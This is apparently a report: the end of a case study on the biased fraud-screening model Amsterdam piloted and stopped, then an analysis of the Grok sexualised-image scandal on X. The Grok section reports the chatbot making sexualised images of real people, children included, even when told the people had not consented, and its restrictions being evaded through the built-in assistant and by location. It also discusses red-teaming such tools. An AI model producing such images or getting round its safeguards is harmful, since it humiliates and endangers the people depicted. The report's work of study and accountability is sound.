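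Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it reasonably wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but this measure made the problem look smaller. Among all applicants, non-Dutch people were 29 percent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, they were 70 percent more likely. The figures differ because about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged.

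Narrowing the gap between groups on one measure can also widen it on another. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong (the false discovery rate). If the model still flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants, 26 percent of those flags would have to be wrong for the share wrongly flagged to match the Dutch figure of 13.7 percent. The gap in the false discovery rate would then grow from 6 percentage points to 14. That gap did grow substantially when the city later corrected the model.

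### The first version and the fix

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

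To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. In the standard method, each case's weight is the number of such cases one would expect if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. With 1,000 invented cases, half of them labelled worth investigating, the weights would be:

| Nationality | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
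|---|---|---|
| Non-Western (400 people) | 240 cases, weight 0.83 | 160 cases, weight 1.25 |
| Western (600 people) | 260 cases, weight 1.15 | 340 cases, weight 0.88 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate non-Western applicants with problems. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

In the retest on historical data, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct any other difference, and the one between men and women remained.

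Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could treat groups equally overall and still disadvantage a subgroup, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse later found a similar problem with full-time parents. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag them than other applicants, and the reweighting widened the gap. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

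### The live pilot

The city's project page dates the pilot from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August. The model's flags now had consequences for applicants. It flagged more people than the city had intended, and the bias had mostly reversed:

| | Nationality: who was wrongly flagged more often | Sex: who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
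| First version, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, historical data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

With about 1,600 applications, a gap of 22 percent could be partly due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. That is 80 men and about 98 women, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men and 36.6 percent of the women, the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

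This may be why the city described the same pilot more cautiously. On its project page, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive because staff could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. De Koning likewise said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city had promised a fair system, so even an inconclusive result was a reason to stop.

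### Smart Check against the caseworkers

Before the pilot, Amsterdam took the unusual step of measuring its own caseworkers' bias, which gave it a human baseline for fairness as well as accuracy. The city needed this baseline to learn that caseworkers also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and that the first version of the model was more biased than they were.

Lighthouse and the city disagree about whether the model improved detection. Lighthouse reports that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the chance that a flagged application needed one barely changed from the old process. According to the city's project page, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published the totals and code behind its analysis. But Lighthouse's data has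 flaws, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The pilot's design made the disagreement hard to settle. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications at the start, which may refer to an earlier phase. Comparing the model with the previous year's caseworkers is weaker than comparing both on the same applications, because the applicants may also have changed.

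In a parallel trial, caseworkers and the model would have screened every application separately. Experts would then have judged each application that either had flagged, without knowing which had flagged it. The city would also have needed to check a random sample of the applications that neither had flagged, to estimate how many problems both had missed. A desk review would be enough for this sample, since home visits to people nobody suspected would be hard to justify.

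### Why the historical result did not hold

More than half of the past cases in the training data were labeled "investigation-worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. A score of 0.56 therefore meant something different in live use.

Suppose the score is an accurate probability for the training data, where half the cases deserve investigation, but only 7 percent of live applications do. In the training data, the odds at the 0.56 threshold are 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. In live use the starting odds are 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075 to 1, and multiplying the two gives 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9 percent. Roughly ten out of eleven applicants who just reached the threshold would not have needed an investigation. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 for it to mark a 56 percent probability in live use.

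Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low, which it considers easy to fix, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain. One possibility is that reweighting went too far for live applicants. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets in which 7 to 14 percent of people had the condition the model was meant to detect. Reweighting brought the groups' results closer together, but partly by making them worse for the group in which the condition was more common. When that group was a minority, the model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the group. About three-quarters of the reduction in the gap between groups came from this deterioration, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

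The harm in Amsterdam was a needless investigation, rather than a missed case as in medicine, so it would fall on the group whose scores went up, here Western applicants. The simulations did not model Amsterdam and used accurate labels, so they show only that a fix can shift errors in this way. The city's labels came from staff judgements, which the city admitted were subjective. Staff also decided during the pilot which flags were mistakes, and if they were quicker to clear Dutch applicants, that alone would have raised the Dutch error rate.

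### Updating the assessment after a fix

A reweighted model is a new version, so all the earlier results are out of date, including those for groups the fix was not meant to help. Amsterdam retested the model by nationality and found the improvement it sought. An updated assessment should also have reported results for parents and, where there were enough cases, for combinations such as non-Western women. It should have stated that the equal error rates came from historical data and might not hold for new applicants.

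The city could then have tested the new version on that spring's applications without affecting the applicants, as it had done with the old one. It would have needed to use this data to set the threshold, and to decide in advance what would end the trial, such as wrongly flagging one group 20 percent more often than another after a minimum number of cases. The pilot had two criteria, whether the model was unbiased and whether it beat the caseworkers, but the published accounts give no numerical limit for either.

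The city's public register entry also needed an update. The city last changed it in September 2025, about two years after the pilot ended. The entry lists the model as "out of use" but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and selects applications better than staff do. A city considering a similar system could read this and conclude that Smart Check had worked.

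### Did the assessment work?

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and the model's usefulness was unproven. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

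There is a good case that the assessment worked. The city looked for bias, released its code to journalists, kept the trial small and abandoned a project that staff had worked on for years. The model exposed few people to its mistakes compared with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but the alderman refused.

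De Zwart thinks the process failed much earlier. In his view the city used every tool of responsible AI and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) make the related legal argument that registers and human rights assessments do not by themselves lead to responsible algorithms, because choosing a model's variables and fairness measures involves value judgements that general rules leave open. They propose that panels publish reasoned judgements on individual cases, which others can build on. All three have roles at Algorithm Audit, an organisation that convenes such panels.

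The order of events supports de Zwart. The Participation Council asked in March 2022 whether the model should exist, and the city responded by changing the model. The project stopped 20 months later because of the bias results. If the error rates had been equal, it would probably have continued without the city answering the council's question. Amsterdam's quality checks for digital projects now start with that question, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026).

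But the welfare system was still unfair after the city rejected the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had analyzed and found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

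## Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. Amsterdam had limited its welfare model to a small pilot, but X offered photo editing on a platform with millions of users and announced new restrictions after the pictures had spread. UK and EU law require X to assess the risks of major changes before making them, and regulators are still investigating whether it did.

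### How the misuse spread

Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok as a general-purpose chatbot. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* points out that X then built a version into its platform, which gave Grok a much wider audience. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has deployed Grok since 2024 to generate text and images, among other uses. By late 2025, users could also give Grok a photograph of a real person and describe in a few words how to change it. Someone who wanted to humiliate a colleague could then make the picture and publish it in the same app.

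The misuse spread within days. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The researchers found that 81 percent presented as women and 2 percent appeared to be 18 or younger. Six percent showed public figures, about a third of them politicians. The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January.

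Even one real case would require a fix, but these percentages are not failure rates. "Minimal attire" could include pictures of invented people or pictures that users made of themselves. The researchers also used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and if it misclassified just 1 percent of the adults as young, about half of the people it flagged would be adults.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. This count shows the extent of the harm better than a percentage does, but it leaves out adults, who were probably most of the victims.

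### X's restrictions and what testers found

X's first public response, in early January, was a warning from its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A warning does not make the system less likely to comply with a request, though it may deter some people from making one. BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok* reports that Indian officials said X had "accepted its mistake" and promised stronger safeguards.

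Later that month, X announced that Grok would block the "undressing" of real people in countries where this is illegal. IT Brief UK noted that X had not indicated that the change would apply worldwide. If the block depends on the user's location, someone in a country without such a law may still be able to make one of these images of a woman in Leeds, and her friends and employer could see it.

The restrictions also had gaps. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the changes did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that, in tests by Reuters, Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented. This is a more serious failure than misreading an ambiguous request, because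 the prompt contained the reason to refuse.

Ofcom then planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's October update describes a fault in X's age checks but does not include a success rate for requests to undress people, so it is hard to tell how much each restriction reduced the risk.

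### Assessing a change before launch

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of people encountering illegal material. Ofcom says providers must also update this assessment "before making any significant changes to their service". The duty to assess illegal content took effect in March 2025, about nine months before the misuse.

Generating pictures from a description mostly threatens people whose faces the model has learned, such as celebrities, while photo editing threatens anyone whose picture a user can find. X would therefore have a weak argument if it said that photo editing was not a significant change because users could already generate images with Grok.

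The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, including X, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to people's mental health. They must do this every year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), this includes sending the Commission an ad hoc report on such functions "prior to their deployment".

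| | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant change to the service | A function likely to have a critical impact on risk |
| Deadline | Before the change | Before deployment |
| Duty at issue | Updated illegal content risk assessment | Ad hoc risk assessment, with a report to the Commission |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

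The EU test concerns a change's effect on risk, so even a small technical change could be "critical", although the word sounds like a higher threshold than "significant". For example, removing one filter from an image editor might take X's engineers only an afternoon but could increase the number of abusive pictures a hundredfold. There is a good case that the December launch met both tests, because it combined a new way to make illegal images with an immediate audience.

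The deadlines also suit this kind of harm better than the 90 days after a change that Colorado used to allow, or the 45 days that California allows. Misuse was already widespread in AI Forensics' sample, which covered only eight days.

### What X's assessments covered

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included Grok in the reports. If she is right, a platform cannot avoid assessing a chatbot by treating it as another company's product.

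The reports did cover child sexual abuse material. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle also found that X's measures to protect minors focused mainly on checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. Neither would help a child whose photograph an adult uploads. The child may never have had an account, so an assessment limited to X's users would miss one of the groups most at risk.

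These omissions are strong evidence that the annual reports were incomplete. They do not prove that X broke the rule on assessing new functions, because X could have sent the Commission a separate report before launch. The Commission is investigating whether it did.

### The two investigations

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, Ofcom is examining whether X failed to assess the risk of illegal content before introducing or modifying the Grok feature. The case also covers whether X took proportionate steps to prevent such content and removed it quickly.

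Ofcom (2026) published an update in February on the act's limitations for AI chatbots, and Digital Policy Alert records Ofcom's conclusion that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. Ofcom can therefore pursue X for what happened on the social network, but it cannot pursue xAI, which is best placed to explain how it trained and tested the model.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without verified ages could still see pornography, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children without making any finding on them, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The case still covers the duty to assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against X, and aims to publish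 another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, writing that the risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether X sent the required report before deployment. Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* reports that the Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

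By early December 2026, neither regulator had announced a decision or fine over Grok. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that fine was for breaches of transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

A case against Meta suggests what the Commission looks for in a risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) criticised Meta for not properly assessing the severity and probability of scam advertisements, or the specific tactics that scammers repeatedly used. X's "low risk" rating for child abuse material could face similar objections if X never considered what users could do with an image editor. The Meta investigation took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary stage. At the same pace, X would receive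 preliminary findings around September 2028.

Slow investigations weaken a rule that depends on acting before launch. Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) point out in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* that UK regulators also disclose little about what happens to platforms' risk assessments, so outsiders have trouble judging progress. A public summary of each pre-launch assessment would at least show whether the company had considered the most obvious misuses.

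### Would red-teaming have found the problem?

Ordinary red-teaming would almost certainly have found the problem with Grok's image editing, because users needed only a photograph and a short request to trigger it. If Grok had complied with half of such requests, the chance that ten independent attempts would all miss the problem would be about one in 1,000. Testers could have used photographs of consenting adult volunteers.

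Much less is known about what happened before launch. Internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit alleges that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails", according to Vergnolle. A team that small would have struggled to test every new function, but one person could have tried this request in a few minutes. X or xAI may have missed the problem because they tested too little, or may have known about it and launched anyway. An assessment with dated test results would help regulators tell which happened.

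A red team would have been less likely to predict the scale. Testers using a private chat window could have shown that Grok would alter a photograph, but not that thousands of people would copy one another in public. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, by one estimate. If one in 10,000 of them made one abusive picture a month, the total would be about 8,350 a month. The impact assessment should have combined the red-team result with this calculation, the effects on victims, and the time X would need to remove a picture.

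Testers needed to retest the restrictions through every route to the model. Suppose they make 100 requests through Grok's public account and two succeed, but 60 succeed when they make the same requests through the built-in assistant. A report on the public account alone would suggest that the fix had worked, while users could switch to the assistant. Testers would also need to repeat the requests from different countries if the restriction varied with local law.

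### The new EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added the ban and postponed the fundamental rights impact assessment. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

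Some apps exist to "undress" people, and the ban applies to them because of their purpose. For a general tool such as Grok, the test has two parts. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider may not put a system on the market if both of these are true:

- the system's design, training, abilities or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
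- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A rare failure therefore does not automatically make a system illegal. The recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The recitals do not set a maximum failure rate.

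People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited images. A newspaper that uses a poorly protected tool to edit landscape images would not be liable for the provider's missing filter.

The ban on images of adults is also narrower than the misuse on X. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts covered. Many of the "minimal attire" images in AI Forensics' study, such as one that puts a colleague in a bikini, might therefore fall outside the ban. An impact assessment should still count the humiliation these images cause as a harm.

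Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones. Her argument is good for X, since the DSA already required an assessment before the launch. But the DSA applies only to services such as platforms and search engines, so it doesn't cover every standalone undressing app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains. The ban also applies to companies that supply AI systems, which could include xAI.

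### Test records as legal evidence

The new test turns several entries in a red-team report into evidence about whether a product is legal. Suppose a company is about to launch a photo editor. With invented results from tests on consenting adults, its records might bear on the ban as follows:

| Question under the ban | Relevant record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Could the company have foreseen the misuse? | The test plan and earlier complaints | Testers listed undressing as a risk in March |
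| Was the result reproducible? | Repeated attempts | 38 of 50 succeeded |
| Did it require significant technical modification? | The testers' access and methods | An ordinary request in the public app |
| Did the safeguards work? | A retest of the same version and routes | 2 of 400 succeeded after the fix |
| Did the company correct reported misuse? | Dates of reports, fixes and further tests | A user reported a new trick on Monday; the company blocked it on Thursday |

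The first three records would hurt the company if it launched without a fix, because they show that it knew ordinary users could make the images. The retest could help its defence to a limited extent. Two of the 400 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 percent. If users made 100,000 such requests a month, a 0.5 percent rate would produce 500 abusive images, and the company would have to argue that this was a sufficient reduction.

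Avoiding tests so as to have no damaging records would be a poor defence for a company. The ban refers to outcomes that are reasonably foreseeable, so an authority would not need a record showing that someone had foreseen them. After the events on X, few companies could plausibly claim that this misuse surprised them. An authority or journalist could repeat the requests to show that the results were reproducible, and without its own tests the company would have little evidence that its safeguards "demonstrably" worked.

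Testing for child abuse material is harder, because making the images can itself be a crime. The ban's exception for red-teaming depends on a defence under national law, so a company would need legal advice before starting. It should also record the legal basis, who had access and how the team handled any output.

Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The final version could make test records easier to judge by stating how many attempts a company should make, which routes it should cover and how soon it should retest after someone reports a way around the safeguards.
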